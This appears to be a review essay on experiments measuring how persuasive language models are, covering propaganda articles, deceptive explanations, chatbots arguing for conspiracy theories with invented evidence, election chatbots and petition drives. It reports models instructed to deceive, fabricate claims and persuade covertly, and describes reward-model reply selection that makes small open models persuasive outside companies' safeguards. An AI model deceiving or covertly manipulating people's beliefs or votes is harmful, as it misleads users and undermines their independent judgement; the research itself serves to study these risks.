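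This result is compatible with the finding that GPT-2 stories barely changed anyone's views, because the two teams asked different questions. Kreps and her co-authors asked about general attitudes, such as how serious a threat North Korea's weapons posed. Goldstein and colleagues asked about the specific claim in the article, and most readers had presumably never considered whether Saudi Arabia was paying for a wall. Giving someone a new false belief is much easier than changing an old opinion. Several of the six claims were also debatable rather than plainly false, so Goldstein's result isn't purely a measure of deception.

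Goldstein and colleagues expected later models to write propaganda at least as persuasive as GPT-3's. They also pointed out that a campaign could show people many articles with the same message, whereas their experiment showed only one. *Generative propaganda*, a study of a state-backed disinformation site, reports that AI tools helped the site publish more articles on a wider range of subjects. Later models also need less supervision. Kreps and her co-authors had to throw out gibberish, and two of GPT-3's 18 articles did not make the intended point. In the conversational experiments that followed, models wrote to participants live and nobody selected the text.

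### When the model gives reasons

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether explanations change how much an AI system's verdicts affect people's beliefs. They asked 1,192 people to rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, people saw an AI system's verdict on whether the item was true and could revise their answer. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

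Deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines, and lowered belief in true ones, more than a wrong verdict without an explanation did. They were also more persuasive than honest explanations, but this comparison may be uneven. People who already lean towards the right answer can shift their belief further when a deceptive explanation contradicts it than when an honest one confirms it.

At least one item is also mislabeled. The paper lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and its "deceptive" explanation says the box is bright orange. Flight recorders really are bright orange, so anyone the explanation persuaded ended up better informed. One bad item out of 56 won't have produced the overall result, but it shows that even careful researchers can easily get an answer key wrong.

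Neither trust in AI nor scores on a test of reflective thinking reliably predicted who was fooled. People found a deceptive explanation less credible when its reasons didn't support its verdict. Readers can check the logic without knowing the subject, although a more capable model than GPT-3 would presumably make such errors less often.

### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested interactive persuasion with financial incentives. Quiz takers answered ten two-option questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts, and earned more for correct answers. Of the 888 quiz takers, 180 worked alone. The rest chatted about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who earned more for persuading them. For each question, the computer secretly assigned the persuader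 to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. A follow-up study used DeepSeek v3.

| Persuader | Correct when working alone | Steered towards the right answer | Steered towards the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% (+12.2) | 55.1% (−15.1) |
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% (+7.8) | 62.4% (−7.8) |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% (+8.3) | 57.8% (−17.5) |

The DeepSeek row isn't directly comparable with the others, because that study recruited its participants separately and replaced the forecasts with questions on finance and conspiracy theories. The human persuaders were ordinary volunteers, so these results don't measure how the models compare with expert persuaders.

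Both models lowered accuracy by more percentage points when deceiving than they raised it when telling the truth, but they also had more room to lower it. In the first study, people working alone got about 30 per cent of the questions wrong, so Claude could raise accuracy by at most 30 points but could lower it by 70. It corrected about 41 per cent of the answers that would have been wrong (12.2 ÷ 29.8) and changed about 22 per cent of those that would have been right to wrong ones (15.1 ÷ 70.2). By that measure, Claude's effect was about twice as large when it told the truth.

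Some of the right answers, though, were lucky guesses. With two options, people who guess at random are right half the time, so 30 per cent wrong implies that roughly another 30 per cent guessed right and 40 per cent knew the answer. If Claude fooled only the guessers, it talked about half of the lucky ones out of the right answer and 41 per cent of the unlucky ones out of the wrong answer. This split is too neat, especially for questions about illusions, where a wrong answer may be a firm intuition rather than a guess. But it suggests that most of the truth's apparent advantage could come from people who already knew the answer, and people who know little about the subject may not have that protection.

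Knowledge also helps people learn to distrust a model that misleads them, because they have to know enough to catch it at least once. Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about a point with each question, mainly because people stopped following it towards wrong answers. After quiz takers had remained at least 80 per cent confident in a right answer while Claude argued for a wrong one, they went along with Claude 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6 per cent. Catching a human persuader in the same way made almost no difference.

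### Arguing people into a conspiracy theory

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The experiments used people who rated their theory's truth between 25 and 75 out of 100, so that belief had room to rise or fall. A model then argued for or against the theory, and was allowed to invent evidence in either case. A fact-check classed 91 per cent of the theories as false and 2 per cent as true, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

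| Model | Change after arguing for the theory | Change after arguing against it | Claims for the theory that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

GPT-4o's effect on belief did not differ significantly between arguing for a theory and arguing against it. The three newer models changed belief more in both directions, and which direction worked better varied by model. Making more false claims didn't clearly help a model raise belief. Gemini made the highest share of false claims of the three newer models and raised belief the least. Even the most accurate quarter of GPT-4o's conversations in favour of a theory raised belief by more than 10 points in the first two experiments. A model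 can evidently promote a false conclusion by paltering, which means stating true facts but leaving out context.

GPT-5.2 was the exception. When told to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points. Removing GPT-4o's safeguards had made little difference, because the standard version would already argue for almost any theory.

If the AI had argued for a theory, the researchers told the participant after the conversation that it might have lied. A second chatbot then went through the transcript and rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant began at 49 out of 100 on whether the government uses chemtrails to control behaviour, rose to 99 after talking to GPT-4o, and finished at 10.

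This is good evidence that people can recover from AI deception, but the conditions were unusually favorable. Participants were corrected within minutes, told they had been deceived, and given answers to the specific claims they had heard. Someone misled by an anonymous chatbot is unlikely to get such a correction. The researchers were right to correct everyone, but this meant they couldn't measure how long the false beliefs would otherwise have lasted.

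### The same method used to correct beliefs

The technique began as a way of talking people out of conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) that short conversations with GPT-4 lowered belief in a wide range of these theories, and that the change lasted. Costello, Rabb and colleagues say in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) that, in later variants of the experiment, relevant facts and evidence were the main reason the conversations worked.

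That raised the question of what a model can do when few facts exist yet. The researchers recruited 472 people who held conspiratorial views about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, within days of the shooting, and 1,042 who held such views about the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. A conversation with the model lowered belief by about 7 points in each case compared with an unrelated chat. It also lowered belief by about 6 points more than a list of the known facts did. In the Trump experiment, where almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model relied less on evidence than it had with older theories, and more on advising caution and asking people what would change their minds.

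The longer-term results were mixed. Two months after the Trump conversations, people who had taken part in one were less likely to think that the truth about a second attempt on his life would stay hidden. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no significant effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later shooting at a church in Michigan, but found a small reduction in general conspiratorial thinking.

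Election denial was harder to change. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues studied 1,768 people who believed a conspiracy theory about the 2020 American presidential election. Of these, 87 per cent had voted for Trump that year. In the second of two studies, some people talked with a model that tailored its evidence to their stated reasons for believing it, while others debated cats and dogs with a chatbot. On a 0–100 scale of belief that fraud had changed the result, the evidence lowered scores by 2.8 points, from about 67 to 64.

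A third group talked with a model that told them they were wrong but was instructed not to use facts or reasoning. Their belief fell by 3.3 points, about as much. Only the conversation with evidence made people less sure of the particular claim they had described in their own words, by 3.1 points. The comparison is flawed because the model without facts was GPT-4o and the one with evidence was GPT-4-turbo. Still, some people may believe a claim less simply because a chatbot disagrees with them, which is a reason to be careful about crediting facts with every change that follows a factual conversation.

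Across these experiments, the reductions were more than 12 points among people who were unsure, 7 among believers in a new conspiracy theory, and 3 among election deniers. But in the Kirk experiment, the strongest believers moved somewhat more than the others, so conviction doesn't clearly make people harder to correct. Political loyalty may matter more than certainty, but the three groups didn't have the same conversation, so comparing them can't show whether it does.

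### Whether truth has an advantage

Truth could have an advantage because listeners might notice when a claim is false, or because the true side might have better evidence to offer. The conspiracy experiments give little support to the first explanation. When a model could invent evidence, it moved unsure people about as far in the wrong direction as in the right one. Costello and colleagues suggest that this is because people can't check claims mid-conversation. In the first two experiments, participants rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger and more informative than the honest one's, but the honest chatbot received higher overall ratings in an analysis that pooled all four experiments.

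The second has better support. In their third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, whichever side it was on. Arguing against a theory still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but arguing for one raised it by only 4.6. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model ended up arguing against the theory it was meant to promote. The case for a theory was weaker even when the model did try to make it. So the truth had an advantage when the model had to be accurate on both sides. A propagandist has no reason to tell a model to be accurate, though, and inaccuracy is also a problem in political conversations.

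People also changed their minds in different ways, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. False arguments tended to persuade many people that a theory might have some truth to it, while true arguments led a smaller number of people to abandon it.

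The truth had its greatest advantage in what people were willing to say publicly. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After hearing the case against the theory, the proportion who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22. After hearing Claude or Grok argue for the theory, the proportion who would post in favour rose by only about 9 points, a change that narrowly missed statistical significance. Perhaps people are more careful about what they repeat than about what they privately believe, because being wrong in public is embarrassing. The posts were hypothetical, but if real ones follow the same pattern, false beliefs created by AI should spread less easily than corrections.

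### Beyond quizzes and paid volunteers

Quiz takers have little reason to resist a good argument. Changing an answer won't hurt their standing with friends and may earn them money. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this could make people easier to persuade on a quiz than about a belief tied to their identity. They also banned web searches, whereas people outside an experiment can look up a chatbot's claim if they doubt it.

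As in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, paying people to take part probably makes the effects larger than they would be outside the experiments. But participants also received warnings that a real propagandist would not give, and these make the effects smaller. Liu and colleagues told quiz takers that their partner's advice might not be helpful, and the consent form for the conspiracy experiments said that the information might be inaccurate.

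Each participant in these conversations also heard from only one persuader at a time. The conspiracy experiments did follow a false case with a correction, but always in that order, and the researchers vouched for the correction. None of these experiments had an honest model and a dishonest one compete to persuade the same person without anyone telling that person which was which. Such a contest would be closer to an election campaign, where voters hear both sides and many disputed claims have no agreed answer.

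## Experiments in which models argue politics with voters

The question of who should be president has no answer key, so experiments on voters measure how much a model changes people's views, but not whether it moves them toward the right choice. Most of the evidence comes from two studies published on the same day in December 2025. One tested chatbots on voters during real campaigns in three countries. The other, the British study by Hackenburg and colleagues, varied the model, its training and its instructions to find out what makes it persuasive.

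### Three elections and a ballot measure

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, began with the 2024 American presidential election. They had 2,306 people rate their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). Some participants then chose the policy issue that mattered most to them from a list of 19, while others chose a personal quality, such as integrity or charisma. Everyone wrote a few sentences about why it mattered and how the candidates differed on it. The researchers gave each participant's answers to a chatbot that was randomly assigned to argue for Harris or Trump.

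The conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes. To keep the chatbot up to date, the researchers built it from three AI agents. One decided whether a reply needed a web search, another searched, and the third wrote the reply. In 2025 they ran similar experiments about Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre before the Canadian federal election, and about Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki before the Polish presidential election.

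None of these three experiments had a neutral control group. The table gives the gap between people who talked to one candidate's chatbot and people who talked to the other's. For Canada and Poland, it covers only the chatbots with standard instructions.

| Election | People compared | Gap in preference (0–100 scale) | Gap in stated votes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
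| Canada | 766 | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, first round | 523 | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

Each gap is the sum of the effects of two chatbots that moved people in opposite directions. In Canada, Carney's chatbot moved people 4.6 points towards Carney and Poilievre's moved people 5.2 points towards Poilievre, which together make up nearly all of the 10-point gap. In the United States, the two chatbots must have averaged only about 1.4 points each. Vargiu and Nai's figure of 2 to 3 points is closer to the gap than to either chatbot's effect across its whole audience.

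Most of the movement in these averages came from the candidate's opponents, because supporters had little room to like the candidate more. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, about four times the average effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that opposition voters moved by 10 points or more in many cases. The comparison with advertisements slightly favours the chatbot, because it had several minutes of each person's full attention.

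In the American experiment, conversations about policy were more persuasive than conversations about personality. The published estimates imply a gap of about 3.8 points for policy and 1.9 for personality. Canadians and Poles may have moved further than Americans because they knew the candidates less well. Carney had led his party for less than two months when Canada voted, whereas most Americans had held opinions about Trump for years.

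One of the referees whose reports appear in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025) pointed out that a participant might move from 100 to 98 on the scale without considering switching candidates, and asked how many people had actually switched. The stated votes give a partial answer. The share of participants who said they would vote for Harris if the election were held that day was 2.1 percentage points higher after they talked to the chatbot arguing for her, and the chatbot arguing for Trump gained him 1.4 points. Some of the increase could have come from supporters who had planned not to vote.

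In the United States, each chatbot led its own candidate's supporters to rate themselves more likely to vote, by about 2.5 points on a 0–100 scale, although more than half of participants had started at 100. Neither chatbot significantly changed how likely the other candidate's supporters said they were to vote, although in one sample reply the pro-Trump chatbot offered to explore "why your vote might not significantly impact the outcome". In Canada, neither chatbot reliably raised its own side's stated likelihood of voting, and in Poland only the chatbot arguing for Trzaskowski did.

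The largest shifts were on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise and regulate psychedelic drugs. Lin and colleagues grouped about 500 people by their initial support for it.

| Initial support (0–100) | Comparison | Effect on support |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | Chatbot arguing yes, against a control chatbot | +14.8 |
| 20 to 80 | Chatbot arguing yes, against one arguing no | +22.7 |
| Above 80 | Chatbot arguing no, against a control chatbot | −5.6 |

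The middle row again combines two opposite effects, so each chatbot moved people by about 11 points on average. The groups were small. The first figure comes from only 99 strong opponents and could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 24. Opponents also became more favourable to legalising drugs in general, but their views on cannabis didn't change, perhaps because they had made up their minds about it long before.

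### How much was left a month later

More than a month after the American conversations, 84 per cent of the participants answered the questions again. Lin and colleagues estimated that about a third of the shift in candidate preference measured straight after the conversations remained. If everyone who didn't answer again had fully returned to their old opinion, the figure would be a quarter.

This method attributes any change during the conversation to the chatbot, although some people may have changed their minds simply because the survey made them think. A simpler test compares the two groups at the follow-up. By then the gap in preference had shrunk to 26 per cent of its original size, or about three-quarters of a point, which is too small to distinguish from zero in this sample. In stated votes, Harris still had an advantage of 3.0 percentage points among people who had talked to her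 chatbot, almost as much as at first, while Trump's advantage had disappeared.

A third is therefore a reasonable but not firm estimate. In the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, slightly more than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained, which gives the estimate some support.

### Chatbots that could not use facts

The referees saw a version of the study with only the two American experiments. One objected that it only counted the strategies the chatbots used, which couldn't show which ones changed people's minds. The Canadian and Polish experiments address this objection by assigning strategies at random.

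Half of the Canadian participants and a quarter of the Polish participants talked to a chatbot whose instructions banned facts, evidence and reasoned argument. The chatbot used metaphors instead. One sample reply compares Carney to a ship's captain in turbulent waters and the economy to a garden that needs his skilled care.

When the chatbots argued without facts, the gap in preference fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Nawrocki's own supporters even moved 3.3 points towards Trzaskowski after talking to the chatbot that argued for him. In Canada, models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded with the standard instructions.

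The ban covered counter-arguments and critical thinking as well as facts. So the result is good evidence that substance matters, but it can't separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the arguments the chatbot built on them.

### Which changes make a model more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues come closer to isolating the role of information because they tested many more conditions. With nearly 77,000 participants, they could estimate the effect of each thing a campaign or developer might change.

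| Change | Added persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a static message | 2.94 (GPT-4o), 3.60 (GPT-4.5) |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Reward model choosing the replies, open models | 2.32 |
| Reward model choosing the replies, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Information prompt instead of a basic prompt | 2.29 |
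| Personalisation | 0.43 |
| Each additional fact-checkable claim | 0.30 |

The advantage of conversation over a static message was 52 per cent for GPT-4.5. The study reports 41 per cent for GPT-4o, although its point estimates imply 48 per cent.

Larger models were also more persuasive, but by less than one might expect. Among open models that the researchers gave identical post-training, each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.83 points. Among commercial models, which companies had trained in different ways, they found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3, though both are thought to be considerably larger. The two versions of GPT-4o, which are probably the same size and differ in their post-training, were 3.5 points apart. That is more than the study's trend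 line predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive on purpose. Their most successful method used a reward model, a second program that predicts how well a reply will work:

1. They collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone, along with each person's opinion before and after.
2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o on these conversations to predict, from the exchange so far and a possible next reply, how much the person's opinion would change.
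3. In each new conversation, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies every time its turn came.
4. The reward model scored the drafts, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

This procedure improves persuasion entirely by discarding the persuading model's weaker drafts, without training the model itself. For the open models, the effect rose from 7.3 points to about 9.6. With this help, Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, persuaded people at least as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone without much money or computing power could therefore build a strong persuader and avoid whatever safeguards the large companies put on their own models.

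Commercial models gained less, possibly because their drafts were so similar that the reward model had little to choose between. Training the open models instead to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no significant effect on persuasion.

The easiest change to make was to the prompt. With a basic prompt, which told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, the effect was 8.3 points. With the information prompt it was 10.6 points, or 27 per cent more. The next best of the eight prompts beat the basic one by only 1.37 points. Two techniques that political psychologists have studied closely, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the basic prompt. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values. In deep canvassing, the persuader asks questions, listens and exchanges personal experiences.

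The most persuasive prompts also produced the most fact-checkable claims. When prompted to give information, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Across the eight prompts, information density and persuasive effect had an average correlation of 0.77, and each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasive effect.

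The 0.30 can't be read as the effect of adding one fact to a speech, because the researchers randomised the prompts and the models but not the number of claims, and a prompt that produces more claims may also change other things about the conversation. The correlation is also imprecisely estimated, with a range from 0.09 to 0.99. The explanation is still credible because the same pattern appeared repeatedly. The reward model increased both the number of claims and the persuasive effect in open models, and increased both by less in commercial ones. Differences in information density accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75 per cent among commercial models. Later work complicates this explanation, because the information prompt makes some newer models more persuasive and others less so.

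Finally, the researchers estimated how persuasive a campaign could be if it combined the best model, prompt, training and personalisation. The average effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for a typical condition. Among people who initially disagreed, it was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2. The researchers picked the best combinations using one part of the data and measured the effect in another, so lucky results shouldn't have inflated the estimate, as they probably did for the best propaganda articles in Goldstein and colleagues' experiment. The same combinations also made the models less accurate.

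### Facts against psychological profiles

These results count against a common earlier fear about microtargeting, which *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* defines as tailoring a message to a person or group to make it more persuasive. Microtargeting became notorious through Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy whose supposed influence on the Brexit referendum and the 2016 American election was widely publicised. Writing a separate message for every voter used to take too much labour, but language models removed that obstacle. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) warned of a "manipulation machine" that could find and exploit each person's weaknesses with no human involved.

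Some evidence supported the fear. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports experiments in which people rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology, and were willing to give slightly more money to the politician who used them. But people's ratings of how persuasive a message is may differ from how much it changes their minds.

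Microtargeting works only if people respond differently to the same message. Suppose one argument moves every voter by 5 points and another moves every voter by 3. A campaign should then use the first argument on everyone, and knowing more about each voter wouldn't help. Voter profiles help only when the argument that is weaker on average works better on some identifiable group.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalisation in three ways. They told the model the participant's initial opinion and reasons, trained models on conversations labelled with personal details such as age, ideology and party, and gave the same details to the reward model. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points on top of 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point in any of the studies. The information prompt added about five times as much as the average without requiring any personal data.

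The 0.43 points may measure only the value of knowing about people in advance, since every conversation is already personalised when people state their objections and the model answers them. In the Polish experiment, Lin and colleagues told one version of the chatbot not to adapt to the participant's views, questions or reactions, and the gap in preference fell only from 9.9 to 8.4 points. That drop wasn't statistically significant, though the experiment was too small to rule out a much larger one. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that microtargeted messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They found no clear advantage for interaction either, but the much larger British study did.

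Personalization might work better if the model had a good psychological profile of each voter. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models political and demographic details, whereas Simchon and colleagues were concerned with personality. Even a 0.4-point gain from personalization could be useful to a campaign that already holds the data. But a campaign that wants to persuade people with a chatbot would currently do better to work on the facts the chatbot presents than on tailoring its messages to each voter.

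The results fit theories of politically motivated reasoning less well than theories that give information a larger role in forming political opinions. If reasoning is politically motivated, people accept or reject evidence according to whether it suits their side, so facts should do little to move opponents. According to the Elaboration Likelihood Model, by contrast, people who are able and willing to think about a message respond mainly to the strength of its arguments. In the Receive-Accept-Sample model, a stated opinion is a sample of the considerations a person has taken in, so adding new ones should shift it. David Rand, a senior author of both December studies, told Scientific American that they go against the usual view that political minds are extremely hard to change.

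There are two reasons for caution. A long run of facts may impress people who aren't weighing any of them, because they take the number of claims as a sign of expertise. And storytelling or deep canvassing may fail for a chatbot because people doubt that it has feelings or experiences to share, so a human canvasser might still do better with a story than with a list of statistics.

### Attention that a campaign would have to win

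Participants in all these experiments had agreed to talk to an AI as part of a paid survey. Payment doesn't fully explain why they stayed, since people in the large British study could leave after two rounds and keep their fee, but on average went on much longer. Relying on volunteers probably selected people who were easier for a chatbot to persuade. In an exploratory analysis of the Canadian data, the effect was larger among people who trusted AI more, and such people are presumably more likely to sign up. Weighting the British sample to match the census for age, sex and education barely changed the results, so the sample's makeup seems to matter less, but weighting can't account for people who would never start such a conversation.

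The chatbot's persuasiveness may also depend on what participants believed about it. Nature Asia (2025) describes them as aware that the AI would try to persuade them. But according to the supplement to the study by Lin and colleagues, at least in the American experiment, the researchers told people beforehand that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and explained its instructions only afterwards. Voters might be more resistant to a chatbot that carried a party's name, so a law requiring campaigns to identify their chatbots could make them less persuasive as well as inform voters.

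No voter in these experiments talked to chatbots from both sides, so we don't know how the effects would combine. The two Canadian chatbots were about equally persuasive, and if every voter had talked to both, their effects might largely have cancelled out. In that case, the advantage would go to whichever campaign got more people to talk to its chatbot. The chatbot a voter talked to last could also have more influence, or hearing confident arguments from both could make people distrust both chatbots.

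Most measurements came within minutes of the conversation, when the arguments were fresh and participants may have felt some pressure to show they had listened. Follow-ups suggest that more than half of the effect fades within about a month. A campaign would therefore want to reach people shortly before they vote, which is also when they hear most from its opponents.

### Changing opinions and prompting action

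Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured what people did, whereas both December studies relied on what people said about their opinions and intentions. They ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both. Each participant talked to a model about a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition or the treatment of pigs. The researchers told the model to get a signature without revealing that it was trying to persuade. Participants could then open a separate website and sign with their name and email address, and the researchers counted only those who completed every step.

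In the first experiment, people who had discussed the petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it than people who had discussed an unrelated topic. In the second, they were 19.7 points more likely. The effect on donations was smaller. In the first experiment, people who had discussed the petition gave the organisation behind it an extra 8 pence from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4.

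The surprise was that the techniques that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, prompts that supplied facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but had about the same effect on signing. The second experiment compared eight strategies:

| Strategy | Added signatures (percentage points) |
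|---|---|
| All strategies available, model chooses | 23.7 |
| Helping people plan when and how to act | 21.2 |
| Building up from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

The table leaves out four strategies whose results fell in between. Facts came last at getting people to sign, although they were among the best ways to change opinions. Opinions tended to change more in conditions where people said they had learned more, but signing had no such link with learning.

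A likely explanation is that the two outcomes depend on different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already did. Someone who already wants to protect trees doesn't need more facts about them, but may need a reason to sign today. Political scientists have long distinguished between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters.

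The statistical evidence for the split is limited. Across conditions, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second. With only 15 conditions in the first and eight in the second, both results are compatible with a true correlation of 0.5. The correlations also compare techniques, not people, so they don't show that a person's opinions are unrelated to what they sign. The information prompt's poor performance in both experiments is stronger evidence for the split.

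Signing a petition is also a small act, and it came straight after the conversation, whereas voting takes more effort and usually happens later. Still, the results give reason not to rank chatbots, prompts or human persuaders by their effect on opinions alone. Researchers took this into account in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which compared Claude Opus 4.6 with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. For the contest over real donations, they told the model to concentrate on what a gift would achieve, and it outperformed the canvassers at raising money as well as at changing opinions.

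## Contests between models and human persuaders

Before 2026, researchers had run only a few contests between models and human persuaders. Most used older models, and the results were mixed.

### The record up to 2025

Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, collected messages from professional political consultants and had GPT-4 write messages on the same three issues. They showed the messages to 4,955 Americans, balanced between Democrats and Republicans. GPT-4 wrote some messages in its own manner, and for others the researchers told it to adopt the language and beliefs of one party without naming the party. The table shows how many points further GPT-4's messages moved readers than the consultants' messages did. A minus sign means the consultants did better.

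| Position argued | GPT-4 in its own manner | GPT-4 imitating the reader's party |
|---|---|---|
| American elections are rigged | +4.1 | +6.7 |
| Deportations are a good solution | +3.4 | +4.9 |
| Vaccine mandates are a bad response | +6.3 | +5.9 |
| American elections are not rigged | +0.9 | −1.6 |
| Deportations are not a good solution | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | +1.5 | +1.2 |

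GPT-4 was more persuasive than the consultants on the three positions associated with the American right and about as persuasive on the three associated with the left, where none of the differences was statistically significant. The study's overall averages hide this pattern because they group messages by whether they argue for or against a statement, and each group mixes left and right positions. The pattern may have as much to do with the consultants as with GPT-4. If the consultants had little practice arguing that elections are rigged, GPT-4 would do better on that position without being unusually persuasive.

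*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports an experiment in which 900 Americans each debated either GPT-4 or another participant live, on subjects such as school uniforms. Each debate allowed four minutes for an opening argument, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. A computer chose the topic and assigned the sides. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

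Without those details, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as the human opponents, with no significant difference between them. With the details, GPT-4 raised the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent by 81 per cent, compared with a human opponent who lacked them. GPT-4 was therefore the more persuasive of the two in 64.4 per cent of the cases where they were not equally persuasive (1.812 ÷ 2.812). Human opponents who received the details did no better than those who didn't, perhaps because they had to read and use them within the time limit.

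This seems to conflict with the large British study by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which personalisation added less than half a point. Chance may partly explain the difference, since the 81 per cent could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 161, and the gap between GPT-4 with the details and GPT-4 without them was only just significant. Message length may also matter. The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it wrote less than its human opponents. Choosing points that suit the listener helps a lot when a persuader can make only two or three, but it matters less when a model makes 25 claims in a conversation.

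*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the GPT-4 debates and the test of GPT-3 propaganda by Goldstein and colleagues. On average, models were more persuasive than humans by 0.02 standard deviations, with a range from −0.05 to 0.09. If opinions on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average lead is half a point and the top of the range is about 2 points.

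That average covers very different results, and sampling error can't explain about three-quarters of the variation between them. In an analysis that considered several possible causes of this variation together, models did better in conversation than with single messages. But the same analysis found GPT-3 more persuasive than GPT-4 and estimated six numbers from only 12 results, so it deserves little weight.

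The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 results came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. "No consistent difference" therefore fairly describes those models but is weak evidence about later ones.

### Chatbots against a campaign video

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* covers newer models in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. In August 2025, some participants considered whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower fees that state colleges charge state residents. Compared with a placebo video, talking to a chatbot raised the share of people who supported this by 20.3 percentage points, and watching a human advocate raised it by 13.5. These figures are changes in the share of supporters, so they can't be compared directly with effects on a 0–100 scale.

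Other participants considered an increase in the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour, which the chatbots opposed. A technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page, so the researchers borrowed a result from an earlier experiment with a similar video. After they adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants, the video's effect was 5.9 percentage points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. This comparison is weaker than the one on immigration because the researchers did not randomly assign participants to the chatbots or the video. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the adjustment. Without it, the video's effect was 9.7 points, which is still smaller than the chatbots' effect.

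The contest was uneven because the chatbots could answer objections and had at least four times as many words to make their case. A chatbot typically wrote 614 words in a conversation, while a video of 30 to 60 seconds has room for 75 to 150 words at 150 words a minute.

In August, Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive of four models on both issues. A second experiment in November tested newer models on people who disagreed with the chatbot's position. Half of the chatbots received a basic prompt, and the other half the information prompt that had worked best in the large British study.

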